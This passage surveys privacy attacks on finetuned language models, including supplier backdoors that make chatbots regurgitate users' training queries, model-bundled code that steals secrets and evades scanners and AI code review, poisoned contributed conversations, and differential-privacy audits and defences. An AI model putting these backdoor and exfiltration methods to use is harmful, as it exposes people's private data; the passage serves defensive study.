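A phone number has only about ten digits, so a model has few chances to get one wrong. The Enron emails have been public for over twenty years, so the models may have seen some of the numbers in pretraining. But the increase with repetition comes from the finetuning. Someone who already has most of an email thread could plausibly use this attack to get the missing number.

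An attacker who knows only the subject of the data can recover much less of it. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, finetuned four chat models on about 5,000 maths or coding questions and asked them for questions on a long list of topics, averaging 100 outputs per topic. They recovered between 1.2% and 2.4% of the training questions (around 60 to 120) almost word for word. The same requests to the models before finetuning produced at most 0.5%. Ordinary finetuning therefore leaked a small part of the data to someone who had no fragment of it.

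### A backdoor that repeats training queries

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) showed that a dishonest supplier can greatly increase this leakage. Their attack recovers the users' messages in the developer's finetuning data, which they call training queries. These can be the most sensitive part of the data, as when a patient describes symptoms to a medical chatbot. An attacker who has a training query can send it to the model and get a reply similar to the one in the data.

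A chat model processes a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each user and assistant turn begins. Several common finetuning programs compute the loss on the whole text by default, so the model learns to write users' messages as well as replies, although a chatbot only needs to write replies.

Someone who controls the raw input can exploit this by supplying the marker that opens the user's turn. The model will then continue with the sort of message it learned from. A hosted chatbot doesn't allow this, because it puts everything the customer types into the user's turn and returns only what the model writes as the assistant. The backdoor gets around this by making the model write users' messages in the assistant's turn.

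The supplier needs only a chat data set of their own to install it. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 examples from the public collection UltraFeedback. From these they made extra examples in which the user gives a secret instruction that includes an opening word, and the assistant replies with a query from the data set that starts with that word. In another 400 examples, no query started with the given word, and the assistant said so. They trained the model on a mix of all these and the ordinary examples, and treated the result as the published model.

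They also tried adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward depended on how much of a real query the output reproduced before its first mistake:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2\,|p|}{|x| + |r|}.$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of the closest training query in tokens, $|r|$ is the length of the output, and $|p|$ is the number of matching tokens at the start. If both texts have 20 tokens and the first 15 match, the reward is 30/40, or 0.75. The paper uses the same formula, under the name "match ratio", to measure how well the attack works.

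The developer then finetunes the model on private data and puts it online. The attacker sends the secret instruction repeatedly, each time with a different common opening word, and collects the replies.

### Why the link survives finetuning

The supplier trains the model on one set of queries, but the attack returns queries from the developer's set, which the supplier has never seen. In the tests, less than 1% of the developer's queries also appeared in the supplier's data.

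Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the backdoor links the secret instruction to the model's general knowledge of what users write, not to particular texts. Finetuning on private data updates that knowledge but has little effect on the link, because the secret instruction is so different from anything in the developer's data.

They checked this with the opening word "Please". They first let the finetuned model write as the user, to see which words it had learned to put next. "Provide" followed "Please" about 16% of the time. When they asked for a training query in the assistant's turn, a model without the backdoor wrote "provide" after "Please" 6% of the time, and the backdoored model did so 17% of the time. They measured the difference between the two turns over all possible next words with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.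 The backdoor reduced it from 0.61 to 0.11. The paper reports the same pattern for other opening words.

More finetuning made the attack stronger, because the model memorized the private queries better. The match ratio kept rising for seven or eight passes over the data. But the attack failed when the developer excluded the queries from the loss, because finetuning then didn't train the model to predict them.

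### How much the backdoor recovers

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The private data were 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, or 5,000 from a collection that includes questions about finance. The following match ratios are for Dolly, with opening words that really occurred in the data and ten outputs per word:

| Model | Average output, no backdoor | Average output, backdoor | Best of ten, no backdoor | Best of ten, backdoor |
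|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 27.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 33.0% | 81.3% |

A real attacker doesn't know the opening words, so in a more realistic test the researchers took common opening words from public data sets, discarded those that didn't seem to occur in the private data, and collected 2,000 outputs for each of the rest. In the best case, they recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 training queries word for word. Fifty opening words were often enough to recover more than half, because a few words start most messages.

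The evaluation somewhat favored the attacker because the researchers built their list of opening words partly from Dolly, which also served as the private data in half the tests. The 30 most common openings from the other sources still covered 63.6% of Dolly's queries.

The highest recovery rate, 94.9%, was for Qwen2.5-32B under ideal conditions. The attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, and collected 200 outputs for each training query, or about a million in total. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Dolly, the attack recovered 39.6% of the queries, compared with 9.1% for a model without the backdoor.

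The paper also claims success on a set of maths problems, but the table for that test repeats the finance results digit for digit, which is probably a copying error. In a separate experiment on the same kind of maths problems, Llama3.1-8B had a high average match ratio of 50.9%.

A developer would be unlikely to notice the backdoor by measuring the model's quality. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. The attack worked about as well when the developer trained only small LoRA modules, whereas Feng and Tramèr's data traps have been tested only when all the weights are finetuned. The attack also still worked when the finished model's weights were stored with fewer digits, as is common.

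Furukawa and Oprea got far weaker results when they repeated the attack. Across four models and three data sets, the attack recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of the training queries, even though they also counted near-verbatim matches. In six of the twelve combinations of model and data set, it recovered less than the same requests did from a model without a backdoor.

Several differences could explain this. Furukawa and Oprea finetuned for three passes instead of five, and they started from models that already had chat training. Their maths and coding questions were also long, averaging 64 and 170 tokens, so each output had more chances to go wrong. But the attack also did poorly on the finance queries, which averaged only 12 tokens. The number of outputs doesn't fully explain the gap either, since they collected about 20,000 for the finance data. The backdoor achieved 76.3% under favourable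 conditions, so developers shouldn't treat that as a typical rate.

### Telling real queries from invented ones

The recovery rates above measure recall, the share of training queries that appear among the outputs, but not precision, the share of outputs that are real training queries. With 50 opening words and 2,000 outputs for each, an attacker has up to 100,000 texts, many of them duplicated or made up. The researchers could pick out the real ones by comparing them with the training data, which an attacker doesn't have.

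Models sometimes invent text that could pass for training data. Zhang and colleagues describe outputs that had the right topic but the wrong details. Even an output that matches the training data may not show memorization, because a model can guess short, ordinary questions. Furukawa and Oprea found that models often generated questions resembling the finance data before any finetuning on it.

Repetition is one clue, since a model tends to produce a memorized query again and again. Zhang and colleagues used this to decide which opening words occur in the private data. They gave each word a score:

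$$0.6 \times (\text{share of outputs that aren't refusals}) + 0.4 \times (\text{share taken up by the most common output}).$$

If 10 of 100 outputs are refusals and the most common output appears 30 times, the score is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. The method keeps opening words that score above 0.6. On a test with equal numbers of real and false opening words, it classified 73% to 82% correctly for Dolly and 67% to 76% for the finance data. It filters out whole groups of bad outputs, but doesn't confirm that any particular query is real.

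An attacker who can see token probabilities can use them to check individual outputs. In Al Sahili and colleagues' phone number test, a randomly chosen correct number had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 91% of the time.

That still leaves a trade-off between recall and precision. In another of their tests, on pretraining text, the model's best guess was right for about 508 of 1,000 passages. They then set a probability threshold that only 5% of the wrong guesses passed. By their figures, about 189 correct guesses and 25 wrong ones would remain. Precision would rise from 51% to 88%, but the attacker would lose more than half of the correct guesses.

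How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for a named patient's record has to know whether the record is real, but someone training a competing model can use invented questions too. Furukawa and Oprea collected questions from an ordinary finetuned model, asked it for the answers and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the results. The copy's average BLEU score on maths answers rose from 24.0 to 30.3, close to the original finetuned model's 32.5. However, they had selected the questions most similar to the real training data, which an attacker couldn't do.

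### Malicious code that comes with the model

Zhang and colleagues' attack relies on predictable openings, so it is poorly suited to extracting passwords, access keys and other random strings. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets such strings.

One attack uses program code instead of altered weights. Many published models come with their own code, which developers must run to load the model. Li and colleagues found that this was true of nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face. The code stays active during finetuning and processes all the private data, so a malicious supplier can use it to interfere with training. This works even if the developer's computer is offline, because the stolen data leaves later, through the finished model's answers.

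The malicious code scans the training text for strings that look like secrets. It assigns each one a number and trains the model to return the secret when given that number. It repeats this training several times because the model would otherwise forget a secret that appears only once. It also leaves the extra training out of the loss shown to the developer. Once the model is online, the attacker sends it one number after another to retrieve the secrets.

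The attack also solves the precision problem of telling real secrets from invented ones. The model memorizes each secret along with a short check code calculated from the secret and its number. The attacker recalculates the code for each answer and discards the answer if the codes don't match. In tests on emails, this check caught every invented secret and wrongly rejected at most 2.7% of the real ones.

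Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three data sets. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens. The attack recovered 98% to 100% of them exactly from a model with 3 billion parameters, while the model's performance on its main task fell by less than 3%. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of them. The recovery rate fell as the number of secrets grew. It was 67% for the same model and 85% for one with 8 billion parameters when secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens. The attacker must also decide in advance what kinds of secret to look for, so this attack wouldn't pick up a patient's description of symptoms unless the code had a rule for it.

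### Attacks that need less control over the model

PreCurious, an earlier attack published by Liu, Wang, Cao and Xiong in 2024, also starts with a dishonest supplier. The supplier adjusts the pretrained weights so that the model memorizes more during finetuning, instead of teaching it to respond to a secret instruction. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack works well only if the attacker has similar data from the developer's task. They also say that it recovers plain text, not chat queries, and needs an interface that lets the attacker supply text for the model to continue. It is therefore poorly suited to a chatbot that returns only assistant replies.

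Many developers finetune on conversations that users contribute. In Furukawa and Oprea's own attack, the attacker is one of those users, so the attack doesn't need a dishonest supplier. For each question the attacker contributes, they add a second conversation in which a user asks for a question on that topic and the assistant replies with the contributed question. This teaches the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's questions.

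With 50 such examples planted among about 5,000 genuine ones, the attack recovered 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word for Qwen2.5-14B on maths, up from 2.38%. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths and coding, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. With 100 planted examples and ten times as many requests, the attack recovered 19.3% of the maths questions from Qwen2.5-7B. Increasing the genuine data from 2,500 to 10,000 examples didn't weaken the attack.

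The gains were uneven. With 100 planted examples, recovery from Qwen2.5-7B on maths and coding barely changed, from 1.19% to 1.28%. On the finance data, both Qwen models leaked slightly less with the planted examples than without them. The main tests also favoured the attacker because the planted questions came from the same data set as the genuine ones. When the attacker could only chat with a bot whose conversations the developer later used for training, recovery from Qwen2.5-14B on maths was 3.49% instead of 8.44%.

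| What the attacker tampers with | What the developer has to do | What the attacker recovers | Highest reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Finetune the supplier's model, with loss on users' messages | Users' messages | 76.3% word for word, or 94.9% under ideal conditions |
| Code supplied with the model | Run the code during finetuning | Secrets in chosen formats | 98% to 100% of planted secrets in the main tests |
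| Contributed conversations | Include them in the finetuning data | Other contributors' questions | 19.3% almost word for word |

These percentages come from different data and count different things, so they can't be used to judge which attack is most dangerous. The attack on contributed conversations recovers the least, but the most people can carry it out. A developer can avoid the other two by getting both the weights and the code from a supplier they trust, but this doesn't stop a user who contributes a few dozen ordinary-looking conversations and later asks the finished chatbot to produce questions.

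## Membership tests and what differential privacy guarantees

The attacks described so far recover records the attacker has never seen. A membership test instead checks whether the developer trained on a record the attacker already has. Differential privacy provably limits membership tests, and this also limits reconstruction, because anyone who could reconstruct a record from a model would also learn that it was in the training data.

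### What ε promises

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

For example, $S$ could be all the models that give a certain patient's record a confidence score above 0.9. $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often around $10^{-5}$. Apart from that allowance, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds that a record was in the data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

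| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Certainty, starting from 50% | Certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall well below them. They hold for anything the attacker computes from the model, so sending a million more queries or extracting every parameter doesn't raise them.

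### Clipping and noise

DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy, makes two changes to ordinary gradient steps. It first clips each example's gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{clip}(\mathbf{g}_i) + \text{noise}\Big),$$

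where $B$ is the expected batch size. The noise on each parameter has standard deviation $\sigma C$. An accounting method adds up the privacy cost of all the steps to get ε.

Clipping alone would stop the two-pixel data trap described earlier from working. The trap shut because a single step changed its bias by 100. The gradient was (1,600, 400) for the weights and 2,000 for the bias, with a length of about 2,600. After clipping to length 1, the same learning rate changes the bias by less than 0.04, and noise with $\sigma = 1$ typically moves it by 0.05. With changes this small, the trap stays open and stores no readable data.

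Many researchers expected DP-SGD to leak much less than its proven ε allows. The privacy accounting assumes that the target example's whole gradient falls on weights no other example affects, and that the attacker sees every noisy step. An attacker who has only the final model sees only the sum of those steps.

To audit a differential privacy guarantee, researchers train many models with and without a planted record, called a canary, run a membership test on each, and convert the error rates into a lower bound on ε. If the test flags 30% of the models trained with the canary and 1% of the others, ε is at least $\ln 30$, or 3.4, leaving aside $\delta$ and sampling error. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) got bounds close to the proven ε on natural data when the attacker could see all the updates. Bounds from audits of the final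 model alone were far lower. At a proven ε of 8, they were about 2 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, according to *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024).

Developers had good reason to hope that such measurements reflected the true risk, because strong privacy guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best private CIFAR-10 classifiers in an earlier survey reached only 60% accuracy at an ε of about 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80%, while accuracy without privacy exceeds 99%. But theorists have proved better bounds for the final model only under strong assumptions such as convexity, as *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) points out, and neural networks don't satisfy those assumptions.

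### A unit that responds to one record

Feng and Tramèr built a backdoor that creates the worst case in the privacy accounting. The attacker sets the pretrained weights so that one unit in the last hidden layer gives a large output for the target record and zero for every other input. The unit's outgoing weights then change only if the target is in the finetuning data.

Suppose the unit outputs 100 for a picture of a dog, and its outgoing weights are 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The model is at first almost certain that the picture shows a cat. If the developer trains on the picture, the gradient is 100 for the first weight and −100 for the second. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The attacker then queries the model with the picture and sees that the logit for "cat" has dropped from 100 to 90 and the logit for "dog" has risen from 0 to 10. If the developer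 never trained on the picture, both weights are unchanged and the logits move only slightly, because of changes elsewhere in the model.

Feng and Tramèr report that this test is always right without noise. The model must misclassify the target at first, since a confident correct answer produces almost no gradient, and the attacker must know the logits from before finetuning. An attacker who also supplies the final layer can easily meet both conditions, but not if the developer starts that layer from random weights. Each such unit tests for only one record.

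### The backdoor under DP-SGD

Clipping doesn't prevent this backdoor from working. The unit's output is so large that its outgoing weights account for nearly all of the target's gradient, even after clipping. In the example, the gradient shrinks from (100, −100) to about (0.71, −0.71). The attacker subtracts one logit's change from the other's and rescales the result, so that each use of the target adds 1 to a running total and each step adds noise.

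Feng and Tramèr tested this with a small convolutional network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and finetuned on CIFAR-10. They froze the convolutional layers and finetuned either the final layer or the last three, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

| Layers finetuned | Passes over the data | Proven ε | Estimated ε | Estimated as a share of proven | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 3 | 1 | 0.64 | 64% | 36% |
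| Final layer | 27 | 3 | 2.2 | 73% | 42% |
| Final layer | 69 | 5 | 3.6 | 72% | 43% |
| Final layer | 156 | 8 | 5.8 | 72% | 42% |
| Last three layers | 27 | 3 | 2.2 | 72% | 52% |

The estimates assume that the target's gradient falls entirely on the chosen weights. In the experiments at least 97% of it did, and any shortfall lowers the estimates slightly. Feng and Tramèr calculated these values from the distributions of the running total instead of training thousands of models, so the values have no sampling error. But the calculation assumes that the backdoor works as designed at every step. If the target's predicted class changed during training, for example, the gradient would move to other weights.

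Calling 72% "nearly tight" is generous. Because ε is an exponent, the odds multiply by about 320 at ε = 5.8, compared with 2,981 at ε = 8. The result is still far higher than earlier audits of final models had found.

The estimate of 5.8 is also easy to misread, because it describes extremely rare outcomes. In the run with an ε of 8, the developer takes 15,600 steps and uses the target in about 156 of them. The running total is therefore about 156 if the target was in the data and 0 if it wasn't, with noise of about 125 either way. An attacker who picks the likelier answer is right about 73% of the time. By the paper's formula, the estimate of 5.8 corresponds to totals above roughly 650, which occur in about one run in 24,000 even when the target was used. In those runs the attacker is almost certain that the target was used. Differential privacy has to cover them because its limit applies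 to every outcome.

Feng and Tramèr conclude that privacy budgets above 8, which at least one production system for federated learning has used, are unsafe when the developer doesn't trust the model's supplier. They are right about the guarantee, because a developer with a proven ε of 8 can't assume that the real figure is 1 or 2. But their conclusion doesn't imply that an attacker would identify most members of such a data set.

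### Poisoning the weights for many targets at once

At about the same time, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) published a second *Privacy Backdoors* paper, subtitled *Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models*. Its less exact approach works on ordinary pretrained models. They start with a list of target records and train the model further before releasing it, so that its loss on those records becomes abnormal. They also train on clean data to preserve the model's general performance.

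For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, they raised the loss on the targets. Finetuning then sharply lowers the loss on targets in the developer's data and leaves it high on the rest. This worked poorly for language models, so they instead made those models memorize all the targets. Finetuning reinforces the targets in the developer's data, and the model gradually forgets the others.

The attacker needs only query access with confidence scores. The following figures give the share of true members that the test caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members:

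| Model and target records | Ordinary model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 pictures | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, ImageNet pictures | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M, records from a collection of personal data | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patients with rare diseases | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The accuracy of the finetuned CLIP models fell by at most about one percentage point, so a developer would probably not notice. For GPT-Neo, the attack identified 66% of members even among records that were not on the attacker's list but came from the same collection. Returning only the five highest log-probabilities reduced the share of members identified among listed targets from 87% to 45%. That share was 33% when the developer used LoRA and 5% with a version of LoRA that stores the model in 4-bit precision.

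Wen and colleagues didn't test DP-SGD, but its guarantee limits their attack as it limits any other membership test. Ignoring $\delta$, for a record that appears once, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members at an ε of 1, and 20% at an ε of 3. At an ε of 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee barely restricts the test.

### What later audits found

Later work on final models mostly supports Feng and Tramèr. Auditors often use "black-box" for an attacker who can't see the intermediate models, but *Beyond Membership* (2025) separates two such cases. In the "hidden-state" setting, the attacker sees the final model and may also interfere with training steps. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only plant a record at the start of training and watch how the trained model responds to it.

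Annamalai and De Cristofaro worked in the black-box setting and varied the starting weights. They first trained the model on similar data, so that ordinary examples produced small gradients and the canary, a blank picture, stood out. At a proven ε of 10, they measured an ε of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41 and 0.69 with random starting weights. Training on similar data first is just good pretraining and adds no hidden unit, so an honest supplier's model could plausibly expose an unusual record in the same way.

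The gap was even smaller when they finetuned only the last layer of a large image model. They report 9.33 for the prepared weights and 9.19 for ordinary ones in their detailed results, but 8.30 and 7.69 in the paper's introduction. At a proven ε of 1, however, the audits of fully trained models found almost nothing, perhaps because 200 models per audit are too few to detect such a small effect.

These measurements are probably somewhat too high. Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the test's cut-off on the same models they used to measure its success, so chance can inflate the result. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found this flaw in many audits and recalculated them, getting valid lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller than the published ones. But Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the same procedure for both kinds of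 starting weights, so the flaw probably doesn't explain the large gap between the two sets of results. Feng and Tramèr's estimates don't have this problem, because they come from known distributions.

Two other papers examine whether hiding the intermediate models improves privacy. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss function for which the proven bound is exact even when the developer releases only the final model. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, let the attacker choose the target's gradients in advance. They found that hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy when the target was used in every step, but found strong evidence of a benefit when it was used in only some steps and the batches were small relative to the noise. Feng and Tramèr's target is in about 1% of the batches, so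 part of their remaining gap may be real protection.

Modi and colleagues modified DP-SGD to reduce what audits can find. Their version scores each example using the privately trained model and filters out outliers during training, without weakening the proven bound. In their tests on planted pictures, the measured ε fell to about zero with little loss of accuracy. They caution that this shows resistance to known attacks and isn't a guarantee, since a better audit could measure a higher ε. The proven ε is therefore still the number to rely on against a hostile supplier.

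### The effect on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their own backdoor, which makes a finetuned chatbot repeat its users' messages. They finetuned a backdoored Llama3.1-8B on 5,000 maths problems and measured the match ratio and the model's accuracy on new problems.

| Finetuning | Average match ratio | Best of ten | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DP-SGD | 50.9% | 83.0% | 14.0% |
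| ε = 4 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| ε = 8 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| ε = 16 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| ε = 50 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| ε = 100 | 1.3% | 4.2% | 4.6% |

DP-SGD stopped the attack at every setting, but the model lost 67% to 91% of its accuracy. Training also took about one and a half times as much memory and time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is far from a practical defense.

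At an ε of 100, the formal guarantee allows the odds to multiply by $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits, so it can't explain the protection. Clipping and noise can still defeat a particular attack when the guarantee is this weak, but here they may have done so partly by preventing the model from learning much. On a different data set, a Llama3.1-8B without the backdoor had an average match ratio of 14.4%, mostly from plausible guesses, so a ratio near 1% suggests that the noise damaged the model's general ability to write such questions.

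This experiment covers one model and one difficult task, and private finetuning can reduce accuracy far less in other cases. In Annamalai and De Cristofaro's test with the large image model, training only the last layer gave 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 91.5% at ε = 10. The pretrained model already provided useful features, so it had little left to learn from the private data. A language model that must learn new skills from private examples could lose more accuracy.

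### One example, any supplier

DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights, including ones an attacker has chosen, and Annamalai and De Cristofaro rely on this property in their audits. The same property makes differential privacy useful against a supplier the developer doesn't trust. A hostile supplier can raise the leakage towards the proven ε but not above it, even if the developer never finds the backdoor or knows that there is one.

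The proof assumes that the program actually clips the gradients and adds the noise. Audits by Nasr and colleagues found bugs in differentially private training code that earlier tests had missed. An attacker could also break this assumption through code that comes with a pretrained model and runs during finetuning. The guarantee applies only to the data used in the private finetuning, so it doesn't protect personal information that the model memorized in pretraining.

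Its largest gap concerns repetition. The definition compares data sets that differ in one example, which may be a single message or hospital visit and not everything about a person. If a fact appears in $k$ examples, removing it means changing all of them, and applying the definition $k$ times multiplies the exponent:

$$e^{\varepsilon} \times e^{\varepsilon} \times \dots \times e^{\varepsilon} = e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

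Wen and colleagues inserted each personal record ten times into GPT-Neo's finetuning data. With an ε of 1 per example, an attacker's odds that such a record was included could rise by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, so an attacker who started at even odds could become 99.995% certain. Limiting that certainty to 73% would require an ε of 0.1 per example, and much more noise. For an address that a customer repeats in fifty support chats, the same limit would require an ε of 0.02 per example.

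## Choosing protections for a finetuned model

DP-SGD limits every attack on the training data, but it can reduce accuracy more than a developer can accept. Other measures reduce accuracy less, but each limits fewer attacks. A developer can apply them first when choosing a supplier, then when finetuning the model, testing it, and setting up the interface. Restrictions on the interface only help if the weights stay private, because anyone who can download the finished model can bypass them.

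### Choosing the supplier

A digital signature or checksum lets a developer confirm that a downloaded file is the one the supplier published. This check can detect a file that an impostor uploaded or someone else altered, but not one that a dishonest supplier tampered with before publishing it.

Inspecting the weights can reveal some backdoors. A simple data trap needs a connecting weight in the hundreds or thousands, which stands out. A developer with a clean copy of the model can also compare the two weight by weight, but there may be no clean copy if the supplier trained the model. The backdoor that makes a chatbot repeat its users' messages is harder to see because the supplier installs it by ordinary training, which changes many weights slightly, as honest finetuning does.

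Keeping the base model secret doesn't help much either, because its supplier can train it to give a nonsense answer to a nonsense question, then use that question to find out which products contain the model. Zhang and colleagues added about 50 examples of such a question and answer to the backdoor training. After finetuning on private data, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the nonsense answer 99% of the time and Llama3.1-8B 81% of the time. Models trained without the extra examples never gave it.

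Refusing to run code that comes with a model is a simpler decision. A finetuning program in Hugging Face's TRL library doesn't load such code unless the developer allows it, according to its documentation, *SFT Trainer*. But many models need such code. Li and colleagues, who built the code that steals passwords and keys during finetuning, cite a count of over 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically. None of the five platforms in that count isolates the code from the rest of the developer's system.

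Scanning the code first is a poor substitute for refusing it. Li and colleagues ran four standard scanners on their malicious code and got no alerts. They also had two AI models review it, one 20 times and the other 10, and neither identified the attack. They concede that a person who traced how data moves through the code might find it. A developer who refuses the code blocks this attack completely, but is still exposed to anything hidden in the weights.

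### Leaving users' messages out of the loss

A developer who finetunes a chatbot can mask users' messages so that the loss is calculated only on the assistant's replies. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that the masked prompt stays in the model's input. The model therefore still learns to answer users' messages, but not to write them.

Zhang and colleagues' backdoor depends on a model that has learned to write its training prompts, so masking the prompts out of the training loss weakens it. For Qwen2.5-7B finetuned on the Dolly instructions, the mask cut the average match ratio from 29.8% to 5.2%, and the best of ten outputs from 63.5% to 14.3%. That is less than can be extracted from an untampered model trained without the mask. Masking seems to make almost no difference to performance when replies are much longer than prompts, although it can matter when replies are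 very short.

Developers can't assume that their software applies the mask. In TRL 1.12, the default depends on the data format. If each record lists a prompt and a completion separately, the loss covers only the completion. If each record is a list of chat messages, the loss covers the whole conversation, including the user's turns, unless the developer turns on `assistant_only_loss`. LlamaFactory, another finetuning program, masks prompts by default. Axolotl's *Template-free prompt construction* describes masking as one of the program's most popular settings.

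The TRL option also needs a chat template that marks where the assistant's text begins and ends. The library adds these marks for well-known model families, but other models may lack them. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, recommends checking one batch by converting the tokens that count towards the loss back into text and reading it. If users' messages appear there, the mask isn't working.

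Masking still lets training data leak in several ways. The model still learns the replies, which may repeat what the user wrote. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of cyberattack reports, computing the loss only on responses. They then prompted the models with fragments of the training text that had sensitive details removed. The outputs contained between 12% and 22% of the sensitive details in the training data, depending on the type of detail, such as email addresses or software versions.

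That result is hard to interpret. The models' task was to answer with codes for vulnerabilities or attack techniques, so most of the sensitive details were probably in the prompts, which the mask covered. Some of the matches may be guesses, since port 80 is easy to guess, and others may come from public reports in the base model's pretraining data. If the rest come from the finetuning data, masking protects prompts less well than Zhang and colleagues' test suggests.

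A data trap can store a prompt even when the loss covers only the reply, because that loss still sends gradients back through the units that processed the prompt, and a trap needs only a gradient. Feng and Tramèr's tampered BERT stored whole questions even though its loss measured only whether it classified them correctly. Malicious code can also add its own loss.

Several other changes to training don't remove Zhang and colleagues' backdoor:

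- **More passes over the data** only strengthen the attack, so fewer should reduce leakage. TRL makes three by default.
- **Safety training** has little effect. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 examples of refusals to the 5,000 private ones. Llama3.1-8B then refused 11.9% of extraction requests instead of 1.8%, but an attacker could ask more often and discard the refusals. Qwen2.5-7B leaked slightly more than before.
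- **Random text at the start of each query** would make opening words useless to the attacker, but the supplier can train a backdoor that doesn't use them. In a test on ordinary queries, this version recovered 41.3% of them, compared with 39.6% for the standard one.

Removing secrets from the data before finetuning helps against every attack, since a model can't leak secrets it wasn't trained on. In practice, some secrets remain in the data. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection by South Korea's privacy regulator that found national ID and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

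### Splitting the data between two models

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't use differential privacy. The developer splits the private data in half and finetunes a separate copy of the model on each half. If a record is in only one half, one of the copies wasn't finetuned on it. The service then combines the copies so that neither can reveal much on its own.

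The simplest way to combine the two copies is to take the smaller of their probabilities for each token and rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose the next token is a digit of a secret number. The copy that saw the record gives the correct digit 91% and each other digit 1%, while the other copy gives every digit 10%. The smaller values are 10% for the correct digit and 1% for each of the others. After rescaling, the correct digit has a probability of 53%, so the secret still leaks.

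Segal and colleagues instead use relative probabilities, dividing each probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities from the same copy. In the example, the first copy's values become 58 for the correct digit and 0.64 for each of the others, and the second copy's values are all 1. Taking the smaller value for each digit and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the correct digit a probability of 15%, not far above the 10% of a blind guess.

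Finetuning also shifts the probabilities of thousands of other tokens, which weakens the guarantee. The method therefore keeps each copy's changes from the pretrained model for only the ten tokens where they matter most, and resets the other tokens' relative probabilities to those of the pretrained model.

Let $r(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the combined model gives to token $y$ after the text $x$, and let $q$ be the copy that never saw the record. Segal and colleagues prove that

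$$\frac{r(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} \le \frac{t_r}{t_q}\,e^{k},$$

where $t_r$ and $t_q$ are the geometric means of the two models' probabilities and $k$ measures how far apart the copies are. On abstracts of maths papers, $k$ was at most 0.004 for 99% of prompts, so $e^k$ was at most 1.004. For the simplest combination, the corresponding factor was about 109,000. The paper argues that $t_r/t_q$ is usually small but doesn't prove it.

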